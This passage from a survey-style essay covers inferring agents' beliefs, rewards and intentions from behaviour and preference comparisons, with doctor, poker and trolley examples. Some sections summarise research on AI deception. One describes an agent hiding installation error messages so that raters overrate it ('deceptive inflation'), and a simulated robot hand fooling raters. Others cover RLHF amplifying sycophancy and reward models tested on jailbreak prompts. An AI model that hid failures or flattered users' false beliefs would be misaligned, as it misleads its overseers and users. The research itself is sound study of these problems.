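Economists face the same difficulty when they try to infer beliefs about what actions lead to. With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy still supplies only 30 independent numbers, but a person's beliefs about which state follows each action in each state can take 360 numbers to describe. Rawat and Rust survey the assumptions that economists use to compensate for the missing information.

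The most common assumption, called rational expectations, is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Economists can then estimate those probabilities from data and treat the beliefs as known. In the powder story, the powder is poison, so an economist making this assumption would wrongly conclude that Grace knew it was poison and wanted her friend dead, or at least didn't mind. Rawat and Rust warn that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without an explicit model of what each action leads to, still make this assumption implicitly.

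Other researchers assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Axel Anderson, Rust and colleagues studied where professional tennis players choose to serve. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form that beliefs could take, they could infer how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. They argue that the players depart from the best strategy because their beliefs are distorted. This approach works because nearly everyone agrees that a professional tennis player wants to win. There is less agreement about what doctors want when they treat dying patients.

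Some models recover more than one thing at a time. William Hoiles and colleagues can estimate both rewards and the cost of information from people's choices, if they assume that gathering information has a cost and that people choose optimally what to pay attention to. Psychologists' models of how people understand each other go further and allow the agent to act on false beliefs. But Rawat and Rust report little work so far on inferring the rewards of people who don't optimize, or on telling whether someone chose badly because of a false belief or a failure to work out the best option. In each case, researchers have to assume something about one part of the mind to infer another.

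### What remains open when the goal is known

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much uncertainty about an agent's beliefs remains under generous assumptions. Their observer can see how well each outcome serves the agent's goal, and knows that the agent always does what it expects to serve that goal best. The agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are also correct in the environment where the observer watches it, a condition they call grounding. Only its beliefs about other situations are unknown.

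In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. A patient's blood pressure has two possible levels, 0 and 1. In the observer's data, 40% of patients are at level 1. Treatment B cures all of these patients, and treatment A cures half. The system will now treat people who also take a second drug, which puts everyone at level 1. Which treatment will it choose?

For the 40% who would have been at level 1 anyway, the data show how well each treatment works. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what the treatments do at that level, so the system may believe anything. In the worst case for B, the system believes that B would cure none of them and A would cure them all, which puts the overall cure rates at 40% for B and 20 + 60 = 80% for A. In the worst case for A, it believes the reverse, and the rates are 100% for B and 20% for A. The system's estimate of B's advantage therefore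 lies somewhere between −40 and +80 percentage points, so two systems with identical records could make opposite choices.

The range narrows if the new situation resembles the old one. If 90% of the original patients had been at level 1, with the same cure rates among them, B would cure at least 90% of patients and A at most 45 + 10 = 55%. The observer could then be certain that the system would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can exclude a decision, for new situations that set some variables to known values. Data from several environments can narrow the range further. If observers know only that something will change, but not how, they cannot exclude any decision, however much data they have.

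The results weaken if the observer is less sure of the goal. If the system has developed its own definition of health, under which at least 90% of real cures count as successes, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −40 points to −64. If nothing is known about how the system's goal relates to the cures, the limit falls to −100 and the record is useless.

Bellot and colleagues also consider whether such a system intends to be fair, meaning that, in its own model of the world, the expected result of a decision would have been the same if the person's race or gender had been different. Behavior alone cannot show this, because every record of it is compatible with both perfect fairness and a large departure from it. Their use of "intends" is broader than the philosophers' idea of an end or a means. Still, what an agent thinks *would* have happened can be part of what it was trying to do,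 and an observer may be unable to recover it even when the goal is known and the behavior is optimal.

### Is there always a fact to recover?

All this work treats beliefs and rewards as hidden quantities that have definite values. Some philosophers doubt that they always do.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with four tens. He has been playing as though he has them, and Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants money, and judges from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he does have them. In this hand the two desires are exact opposites, yet each explains the call when paired with the corresponding belief. This raises the question of whether there is a fact about which desire she acted on.

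**Interpretation and charity.** Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets someone speaking an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and when, but the speaker's acceptance of a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes. If a companion watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl," he may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word differently. To separate meaning from belief, Davidson proposed the principle of charity, which says that the interpreter should assume the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, and work out the meanings from there.

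He extended the idea to desires, using a method that Frank Ramsey devised in the 1920s. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee but doesn't care whether they get "tea if heads, coffee if tails" or the reverse. If the coin itself doesn't matter to them, they must think heads and tails equally likely. Once that belief is known, an interpreter can use further bets to measure how much the person wants various things, and then use those values to measure other beliefs. The method separates belief from desire, but only for someone whose choices are coherent.

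Charity sounds like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, but Davidson gave it a stronger role. He thought that nothing could count as having beliefs unless most of them were true. To believe that the powder is sugar, Grace has to know a good deal about sugar, such as that it is sweet and that people put it in coffee. If she thought that sugar was a bitter metal, there would be little reason to say that her belief was about sugar. Similarly, part of wanting something is tending to do what one thinks will bring it about. On this view, describing the doctor as someone who wants patients to suffer and always gets it wrong misuses the word "want," so the description is not a rival hypothesis that the observer has failed to exclude.

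Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation could fit all the evidence. He compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers record the same facts. He also held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a person's beliefs is all there is to learn. On this view, if no possible behavior would distinguish two agents, every interpretation that fits one fits the other equally well, and there is no further fact about what each believes or wants.

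This is difficult to combine with Davidson's view that the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the act. The two colleagues are supposed to differ in which reason caused what they did. Davidson can hold both views if a difference in causes always affects what a person would say or do. Otherwise, he has to give up one of them.

**The intentional stance.** Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion by thinking about prediction. We take the intentional stance toward something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. For Dennett, anything whose behavior we can predict this way, reliably and in detail, really has beliefs and desires.

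Dennett's best argument is that the stance picks out real patterns. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. They would foresee the exact finger motions that place an order for shares, but they would not see that countless other motions, such as those of making a phone call, would have placed the same order. Someone who knows that the broker wants the shares can see this at once. Dennett also accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person, each with its own successes and failures, and that no deeper fact would make one of them right. He would therefore attribute the same beliefs and desires to two agents that no possible behavior could distinguish, and if it were unclear what one of them intended, he would consider it equally unclear for the other.

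**Inner causes.** Realists reply that intentions are states inside the agent that produce behavior, so the same behavior could come from different intentions. In 1981, Ned Block gave the best-known argument for looking inside the agent. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. It could pass for an intelligent person throughout, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. The machine is a physical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's fixed habit, yet it would count as wanting things if patterns in behavior were enough for that.

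In the poker case, Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know whether she wanted the money or wanted Bob. On this view, two agents could differ in intention even if they would behave alike in every possible situation, and an observer would have to examine the brain or the code to find the difference.

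Reading the code still relies partly on behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that it works only if a variable labeled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. Brain states have no labels, and researchers usually decide what one represents by looking at what triggers it and what it makes the person do. Block's example is persuasive in suggesting that a giant table of replies has no intentions, but it doesn't show what realists need, which is that two ordinary people, each with a working mind, could match in everything they would ever do and still intend different things.

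The dispute does not affect most of the cases an observer is likely to see. Doctors 1 and 2 would act differently if the safer drug were available, and Alice's choice would depend on her desire if she could see Bob's cards. Davidson, Dennett and the realists can all agree that there is a fact about what these people want, even when the existing record doesn't reveal it. They disagree about the two colleagues, and only if those two would keep behaving alike whatever happened.

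## What preference comparisons add

In the ward, the drug always both relieves pain and shortens life, so the health economist never sees a doctor choose between the two effects. But the economist could ask a doctor to compare two written cases, even if neither has ever happened.

Suppose the pain goes away in both cases, but the patient dies sooner in only one. The trouble of giving the drug is the same in both. Doctor 1 values the case without the earlier death at 4 − 1 = 3 and the other at 2. Doctor 2 values them at −1 and 2, respectively.

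The standard model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the softmax rule for two options. If G(A) is the total reward of everything that happens in case A and σ = 1, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A))).

The chance of preferring A to B rises with the difference between A's total reward and B's. Doctor 1 picks the case without the earlier death 73% of the time, and doctor 2 picks it 5% of the time. The log odds are 1 and −3, so the earlier death must be worth −1 to doctor 1 and 3 to doctor 2. The injection records had already shown that relief and death add up to 3 for each doctor, so relief must be worth 4 to doctor 1 and 0 to doctor 2. Asking one question often enough can therefore distinguish the two doctors, which was impossible from the injection records alone.

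The inference assumes that the doctors answer by the same values they act on. Doctor 2 has an obvious reason not to.

### Whole histories and fragments

Skalse and colleagues prove how much of a reward function unlimited comparisons would determine. They consider comparisons between whole histories, which run from a starting state onward, and between fragments, which can start and stop anywhere.

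| What the rater compares | Left open if the rater's noise follows the softmax rule | Left open if the rater makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole histories | Potential shaping (with equal potentials at all starting states); rewards for steps that nobody can reach | The same, plus the scale of the rewards, and possibly more |
| Fragments | Rewards for impossible steps | The same, plus at least the scale; in some environments, nearly everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |

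Comparisons of whole histories can reveal more than demonstrations because a rater judges each outcome separately, while a doctor's choice to prescribe a drug reflects an average over its possible outcomes. In the earlier example, a doctor who wanted a new painkiller to fail prescribed it just as often as one who wanted it to work. If they compared a success with a failure, the doctor who wanted it to fail would prefer the success 2% of the time, and the doctor who wanted it to work would prefer it 98% of the time. Comparing histories with the same starting point still can't detect potential shaping, because it adds the same amount to each of them.

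Comparing fragments also removes the ambiguity from potential shaping. In the coffee example, a rater could compare a fragment that ends once the beans are fetched with one in which nothing happens. Under the original rewards, both are worth 0, so the rater is equally likely to prefer either. Under the shaped rewards, fetching beans is worth 9, and the rater would prefer it more than 99.9% of the time.

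This works only if raters add up the rewards in the fragment they see. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also considers raters who judge by regret, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best one available. For someone with beans in hand, making coffee has a regret of 0 and leaving has a regret of 10. An analyst who thought the rater was adding up rewards would infer rewards of 0 for making coffee and −10 for leaving, which are the shaped values.

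As with demonstrations, noise in raters' choices helps by showing how much two options differ in value. Skalse and colleagues stress that the results for noisy choices depend on the exact form of the noise and on raters answering each question many times. A rater who makes no mistakes can still reveal the relative sizes of rewards by choosing between gambles, much as in Ramsey's method.

The theorems also assume that raters compare everything that could happen. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting a Bradley-Terry model recovers the choice probabilities only for pairs that appear in the data. If no set of scores fits all the choices, the model finds the closest fit, giving the most weight to the pairs compared most often. If an economist never asks about relief without death, any answer about it will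 come only from the assumptions built into the model.

### The rater and the agent

So far, the economist has questioned the doctor whose values the economist wants to know. In most preference learning, a rater instead compares things that somebody else did or wrote, and the inferred values are the rater's.

A woman writes to a health advice line that antibiotics don't cure colds, and asks whether she is right. One adviser replies, "Yes, antibiotics don't work on viruses," to inform her. Another sends the same words because she seems to want agreement. A reward model that takes only the question and the reply as input must give both replies the same score, so the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A rater who disapproves of flattery but sees only this text could not tell which reply to mark down.

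The advisers' replies would differ if another customer wrote that antibiotics *do* cure colds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy in language models as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has signaled. If customers are right nine times out of ten, only one exchange in ten could distinguish the advisers. Even then, a rater who shared the customer's mistake would prefer the flattering reply. In the other nine exchanges, rewarding the reply reinforces whatever produced it, whether concern for the truth or a wish to please.

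### When raters have different aims

Pooling answers can also hide the raters' own aims. Suppose the economist pools anonymous answers from equal numbers of doctors like doctor 1 and doctors like doctor 2. Overall, 39% of answers favor the case without the earlier death, the average of 73% and 5%, so the economist infers that the death is worth 0.45. No doctor in the study has that value, and the average of the two true values is 1.

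Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem hidden context. It arises whenever something that affects the raters' answers is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or the standard they applied. In their example, a company asks students whether a college-admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the students are well off and would slightly prefer to read about something else, but a few need the grant badly. If 80% of the answers are against mentioning it, the chatbot learns to leave it out, however much the other 20% would have gained.

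Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare all pairs of options equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders options by their average chance of beating another option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that this favors compromises that nobody strongly objects to over answers that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons alone.

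They tested the problem on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had judged half the pairs of chatbot replies by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The model trained only on harmlessness judgments scored the harmful reply higher for 4% of the prompts, compared with 52% for the model trained only on helpfulness judgments and 25% for the model trained on both. They also trained models on both kinds of judgment to estimate a range of scores for each reply. Using a score near the bottom of that range lowered the figure from 25% to 13% in one version. The spread of scores indicated that raters had applied different standards, even though the model had no labels showing which standard applied to which pair.

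Later work examines what extra information would distinguish raters with different aims. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that two types of rater are enough to make the ranking by average reward unlearnable without information about who gave each answer. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show why one either-or answer from each rater cannot reveal the mixture of aims, even with infinitely many raters. Suppose half the raters assign a value of 3 to shortening a patient's life by a month and −3 to lengthening it by a month, while the other half assign the opposite values. Every comparison then splits 50–50, as it would if all the raters were indifferent.

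The remedy is to offer three options. If the third option is to leave the patient's life as it is, raters who don't care will choose it a third of the time. In the divided group, only about 5% will choose it, because nearly everyone prefers one extreme or the other. If the options vary enough and rewards are linear in known features, one such choice per rater is enough to determine the whole mixture.

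Asking the same person twice can also help show whether disagreement reflects fixed preferences or random answers. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a 50–50 split that could come from two fixed camps or from people who answer at random. Two different raters will disagree half the time in either case. One rater asked twice will give different answers half the time if the answers are random, but never if the camps are fixed. A third possibility is that the raters had no preference but had to choose, which an option to abstain would reveal. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to answer as evidence of how strongly they feel, and so can estimate the average reward even from anonymous raters. The method relies on a particular model of how response time depends on strength of preference.

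Asking raters the same question again would not reveal some of the differences between them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both can answer consistently while judging different things. Raters who answer without having a real opinion are easier to catch this way. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

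### When raters see only part of the behavior

A rater's choice also depends on what the rater thinks happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages, while the rater sees only a log. The rater might value a failed installation at −5 and no attempt at 0. If the log shows no error, and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, the rater would value the log at −0.5. An agent that fails and hides the error therefore scores 4.5 more than one that fails and leaves it visible.

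Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such ratings produces a policy worse than the best one, and the best one would not have earned the top ratings, the trained policy must have at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the rater overestimates the agent's performance by more than under the best policy, which raises the ratings. In *overjustification*, the agent accepts a worse result to make the rater underestimate it less, for example by filling the log with unwanted detail for a suspicious rater. The formal definitions do not mention the agent's aims, so an agent that hides errors to keep the log short can meet the definition of deceptive inflation, as can one that hides them to fool the rater.

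An engineer who knows what the rater believes can correct for some of this, but not always all of it. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the rewards for the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. The engineer could raise one reward and lower the other while keeping that average fixed, and no predicted answer would change, much as the economist could shift value from relief to death.

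Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this ambiguity disappears. They use a well-known case from 2017 in which raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and thought it was grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the engineer knows that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping. Such evidence determines the raters' values completely only if what they see produces beliefs varied enough to cover the combinations of features that can really occur. In the software example, some logs would have to make the rater more confident than other logs would that the agent had suppressed errors.

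Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, instead train a second model to look for misconduct in the agent's full record.

### Whether more varied comparisons would expose a motive

Enough varied comparisons will reveal a rater's motives if the comparisons separate the things the rater might value, the economist can tell different kinds of rater apart, and the economist knows what the rater believes about each case. Under these conditions, different motives eventually lead to different choices. The written cases meet the conditions if doctors 1 and 2 answer honestly and under their own names.

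The two colleagues who value relief and an earlier death at 1.5 each are a harder case, because their preferences would match on every comparison of outcomes. For example, each would prefer relief with an earlier death to relief without it 82% of the time. The economist could describe cases in which doctors gave the injection for different reasons, and ask which is worse. The answers would show how much each colleague minds a doctor aiming at death, but not what either colleague was aiming at in the ward.

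Preference comparisons themselves add very little when the agent's own behavior is being rated. The two advisers differ in how they answer the customer with the false belief, and anyone who knew the facts could learn as much by reading their replies without rating them. The ratings show only which reply the rater prefers, and they may also change how the advisers behave. An adviser who wants to please may notice that this rater rewards corrections and begin to correct customers for that reason. That adviser and the honest one will then again write the same replies to every question where the rater knows the answer.

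## Defining intention by what the agent would have done

In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno (2024) uses the example of a smoker to distinguish the effect a person aims for from one the person merely puts up with, even when the two always occur together. The smoker gets pleasure from cigarettes and knows that they also damage the lungs. The smoker would quit if cigarettes stopped giving pleasure but not if they stopped damaging the lungs. Similarly, doctor 1 would have no reason to inject without the relief, and doctor 2 would have no reason to inject without the death.

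Several researchers have turned this idea into a formal definition of intention. Most of these definitions take the agent's values and beliefs as given, so they cannot help the health economist find out what a doctor values. They address the next gap, between a known reward function and an intention.

### Removing an effect from the decision

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) represents a decision as an influence diagram. The diagram has a node for each choice, each event the choice affects and each thing the agent values, with arrows from causes to effects. It determines the agent's best plan and the outcomes the agent can foresee from that plan. The agent's intention is then the smallest set of foreseen outcomes whose removal from the diagram would change the best plan.

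In the injection example, removing the relief lowers the value of injecting from 2 to −2 for doctor 1 and leaves it at 2 for doctor 2. Removing the earlier death raises the value to 3 for doctor 1 and lowers it to −1 for doctor 2. Doing nothing is worth 0, so doctor 1 would not inject without the relief, and doctor 2 would not inject without the earlier death. Doctor 1 therefore intends the relief, and doctor 2 intends the death.

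Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mostly discuss trolley problems. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Hank can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Hank would still throw the switch if the person on the side track weren't there. If the five weren't there, he wouldn't bother, because throwing it takes a little effort. He therefore intends to save the five, and the one death is a side effect.

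In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley will reach the five unless it hits a man on the loop and stops. Hank's plan would be the same if the collision did not kill the man, but it would fail if there were no collision. By this definition, Hank intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

The definition applies to whole plans. Suppose there is one person on the main track and five on the side track, but a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. The best plan is to throw both switches, so someone who throws the first also intends to throw the second, even though the first throw alone seems to send the trolley toward five people.

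An observer may not know what Hank values, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start with probabilities for his possible values and update them by Bayes' rule after seeing what he does. They give a low probability to his wanting anyone dead and 0.55 to his believing that loved ones matter more than strangers.

They tested the model on 100 people recruited online. Each read descriptions of 11 layouts with an ordinary side track, in which the people on the tracks were one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother. Hank threw the switch every time. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it to save those on the main track. In every layout, they were more likely to say that he acted to save than that he acted to kill. They were most likely to infer an intention to kill when throwing the switch killed at least as many people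 as it saved, or when it killed his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, or 0.95 with three adjustable parameters instead of five.

These correlations mainly support the part of the model that infers values. On an ordinary side track, the model treats the killing as intended only if Hank wants the person dead, so the study hardly tested the removal rule. The loop would test the rule better, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people consider throwing the switch less permissible there.

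That difference is real but small. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81% endorsed sacrificing one person on the ordinary side track, 72% on the loop and 51% when it meant pushing a large man off a footbridge. The order was the same in every country, and *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports broadly consistent results from a study of 45 countries. But the visitors said what someone should do, which is only indirect evidence about intention. Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to decide whether the death on the loop is intended or merely foreseen.

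Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, suggest that people judge whether someone did something *intentionally* by asking how strongly the outcome depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen or not to happen. By that test, doctor 1 could count as shortening life intentionally, because a doctor who minded the death as much as doctor 3 does would probably not have injected. Knobe's chairman could count as harming the environment intentionally for a similar reason. The removal rule gives a different answer in both cases because it concerns what the agent acted to achieve.

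### Intending to affect a variable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use causal models, which are sets of equations that show how each variable depends on others. Instead of removing an effect, they ask what the agent would do if the effect were going to happen anyway. An agent who performs an action *intends to affect* a variable if it belongs to a set that meets two conditions:

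1. If every variable in the set were certain to take the value that the action gives it, some alternative action would be at least as good.
2. No smaller part of the set would be enough for this.

The definition uses sets of outcomes because testing one outcome at a time can miss what the agent intends. Suppose Louis plants a bomb under a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch. He wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. A test that considered one death at a time would therefore conclude that he intended neither. He would have no reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths were certain, so under the definition he intends both.

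The second condition, minimality, excludes effects that Louis doesn't care about. Suppose he wants only Rufus dead. The bomb would be pointless if both deaths were certain without it, but also if only Rufus's were. The smallest set of effects whose certainty would make the bomb pointless contains only Rufus's death, so Louis does not intend Sibella's.

The answer can also depend on which alternatives the modeler considers. In another of their examples, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, take one that pays the same and pleases his parents, or not work. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2, and working at −1. He takes the first job, which has a total value of 7.

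If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn money and to impress his girlfriend. Without the job, he would get only 5 or 3 if one of these were guaranteed, but 8 if both were. If the alternative is the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way. Anscombe's question "Why?" is ambiguous in the same way, since "Why did you take that job?" can mean "rather than none" or "rather than the other one." The two doctors have only two options, so the problem doesn't arise for them.

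A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies on the table, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent who intends to affect a variable intends to *bring about* a particular value of it only if that value is the best one the agent considers possible. They admit that "hopes" is sometimes a better word than "intends," as when someone buys a lottery ticket with a $5 million top prize.

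They also address Davidson's example of the climber whose hand loosens on the rope because a murderous thought unnerves him. They hold that an action is intended only if the agent had at least two options, and that the climber had no alternative at that moment. This correctly implies that he didn't let go intentionally, but the modeler must already know that he had lost control. Theories of deviant causal chains were supposed to explain what that loss of control consists in.

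### Guaranteeing an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a guarantee to particular outcomes. In the simplest version of its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

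The same test separates the two doctors:

| | Value of injecting | Value of doing nothing if relief is guaranteed | If death is guaranteed | If both are guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Doctor 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If relief were certain, doctor 1 would do better by doing nothing, since 4 is more than 2, but would still inject if only the death were certain. Doctor 1 therefore intends the relief, and by the same reasoning doctor 2 intends the death. Guaranteeing both effects would also stop either doctor from injecting, but minimality excludes the pair because guaranteeing one effect is already enough.

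The removal rule gave the same answers because the tests are equivalent when there are two options and values are additive. Whether the relief is guaranteed or removed, doctor 1's choice depends only on the death and the trouble of injecting, which make injecting worse than doing nothing by 2. When one event leads to another, guaranteeing an event is easier to interpret than removing it, because the guaranteed event's consequences follow as usual. It is less clear what should happen to the consequences of an event we remove.

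Ward and colleagues use sets for the same reason as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. In one example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. Suppose each is worth 3 and the donation costs 4, so that giving is worth 5. If one benefit is guaranteed whether or not she gives, keeping the money is worth only 3, so she still gives. If any two are guaranteed, keeping the money is worth 6, so she keeps it. Each benefit belongs to a pair that passes the test, so she intends all three. She will also receive the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about. Adding it to a pair doesn't change her choice, so minimality excludes it.

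In the full definition, π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is one it could have followed instead, and Y is a set of variables that includes the outcome in question. The agent intentionally causes the outcome if

expected value of π ≤ expected value of π′ when Y turns out as it would have under π.

The guarantee may apply in only some circumstances, and both Y and the range of circumstances must be as small as possible. This excludes outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure submarines into minefields, but one signal gets lost and the submarine enters a minefield by chance. The spy did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened anyway. Similarly, if a patient's pain was about to stop on its own, doctor 1 did not intentionally relieve it, although the doctor gave the drug for the same purpose as always. The full definition therefore covers what an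 agent intentionally causes in a particular case, so we may have to look at other cases to see the agent's aim.

The definition also covers means. Someone who fetches beans to make coffee would skip the trip if they were guaranteed to have the beans anyway, so they intend to get the beans as well as the coffee. This holds whether the reward function gives 10 for the coffee or, after potential shaping, 9 for the beans, because the test compares total values.

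Ward and colleagues criticize the 2018 requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. They describe a recommendation algorithm that earns points when a user watches its videos. It earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether this happens. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep, but doesn't intend the ordinary watching that explains its choice of videos. Ward and colleagues prove that their own definition avoids this problem, because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

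### A doctor with two sufficient reasons

Suppose doctor 4 values relief at 4 and the earlier death at 3. Injecting is worth 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. Doing nothing is worth 4 if only relief is guaranteed, 3 if only the death is guaranteed, and 7 if both are. Doing nothing is worth more than injecting only when both are guaranteed, so by this test doctor 4 intends both effects.

This is the right answer if doctor 4 injected for both reasons. But either reason would have been enough on its own, since injecting would be worth 3 for the relief alone and 2 for the death alone. Doctor 4 might have acted only to relieve the pain while welcoming the death, as one of the two colleagues did. The colleagues value each effect at 1.5, so injecting is worth 2 to them, and doing nothing is worth 1.5 if one effect is guaranteed and 3 if both are. They would therefore still inject if one effect were guaranteed, but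 not if both were. By this test, each colleague intended both effects, although in the example neither did.

A better formula of the same kind would not help, because these definitions use only an agent's values, beliefs and options, and the colleagues share all three. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a legal definition by Duff, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about and act *because of* that belief. The other definitions lack this last condition. Explaining the "because" requires an account of what moved the person, as it did for Davidson.

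The earlier reply was that an agent who adds up all its values acts on every reason it has. That is a good defense of the definition for an ideal maximizer, but a doctor may put a consideration out of mind while still caring about it.

Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, describes a related test that philosophers use, which is whether the absence of an effect would give the agent *some* reason not to act, or to switch to another act that has the effect. Kamm warns that carrying on without the effect doesn't show that it was unintended, because the agent may have other reasons to continue. If the drug stopped shortening life, Doctor 4 would go on injecting it, but would have one less reason to do so if the death had been one of the doctor's aims.

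### Acting because of an effect without aiming at it

Kamm also gives a case in which the test seems to find an intention that isn't there. An army considers bombing a military facility in a raid that will also kill civilians. The facility will stay out of use only because the community will be too busy grieving to rebuild it. If the civilians were not going to die, the army would call off the raid as pointless. Kamm argues that the army bombs *because* the deaths will occur but not *in order to* cause them. Similarly, someone might go on living because they will not be in pain, but not in order to avoid pain.

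Both kinds of formal definition disagree with Kamm about the raid. Suppose the lasting loss of the facility is worth 10 to the army, the deaths are worth −4 and the raid costs 1, so that bombing is worth 5. If the deaths disappeared from the diagram, the army would gain nothing lasting and would stay at home, so the removal rule treats them as intended. The guarantee test is more complicated:

| What would happen without the raid | Value of not bombing |
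|---|---|
| The facility is destroyed, but nobody dies, so the community rebuilds it | 0 |
| The civilians die, but the facility survives | −4 |
| The facility is destroyed and the civilians die | 6 |

Only destruction and deaths together make bombing unnecessary, so on Ward's definition the army intends both.

Kamm also proposes testing whether the army would take an easy, safe and undetectable extra step to kill the civilians if the bombs destroyed the facility but the civilians unexpectedly survived. If it would not, it didn't intend their deaths. The test resembles Bratman's point that someone who intends an end looks for ways to achieve it. A defender of the formal definitions could answer that the army is relying on the deaths to keep the facility out of use, which is hard to distinguish from using the deaths as a means.

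### Choosing the variables

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that intention depends on how one models the situation. Suppose a model of the loop has separate variables for the collision, the man's death and the trolley's stopping. The collision causes the other two, so someone who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If the model leaves out the collision and has the death stop the trolley, that person intends the death. The two researchers think the second model is reasonable for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

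This is the problem of closeness again. Jonathan Bennett argued that Terror Bomber needs the children only to seem dead. Suppose we model their deaths as making them seem dead, which makes Enemy surrender. Guaranteeing the deaths would then make the raid unnecessary, so Terror Bomber intends the deaths. If we instead model the explosion as killing the children and separately making them seem dead, the deaths are a side effect. The definition gives a clear answer for each model but gives no way to choose between them.

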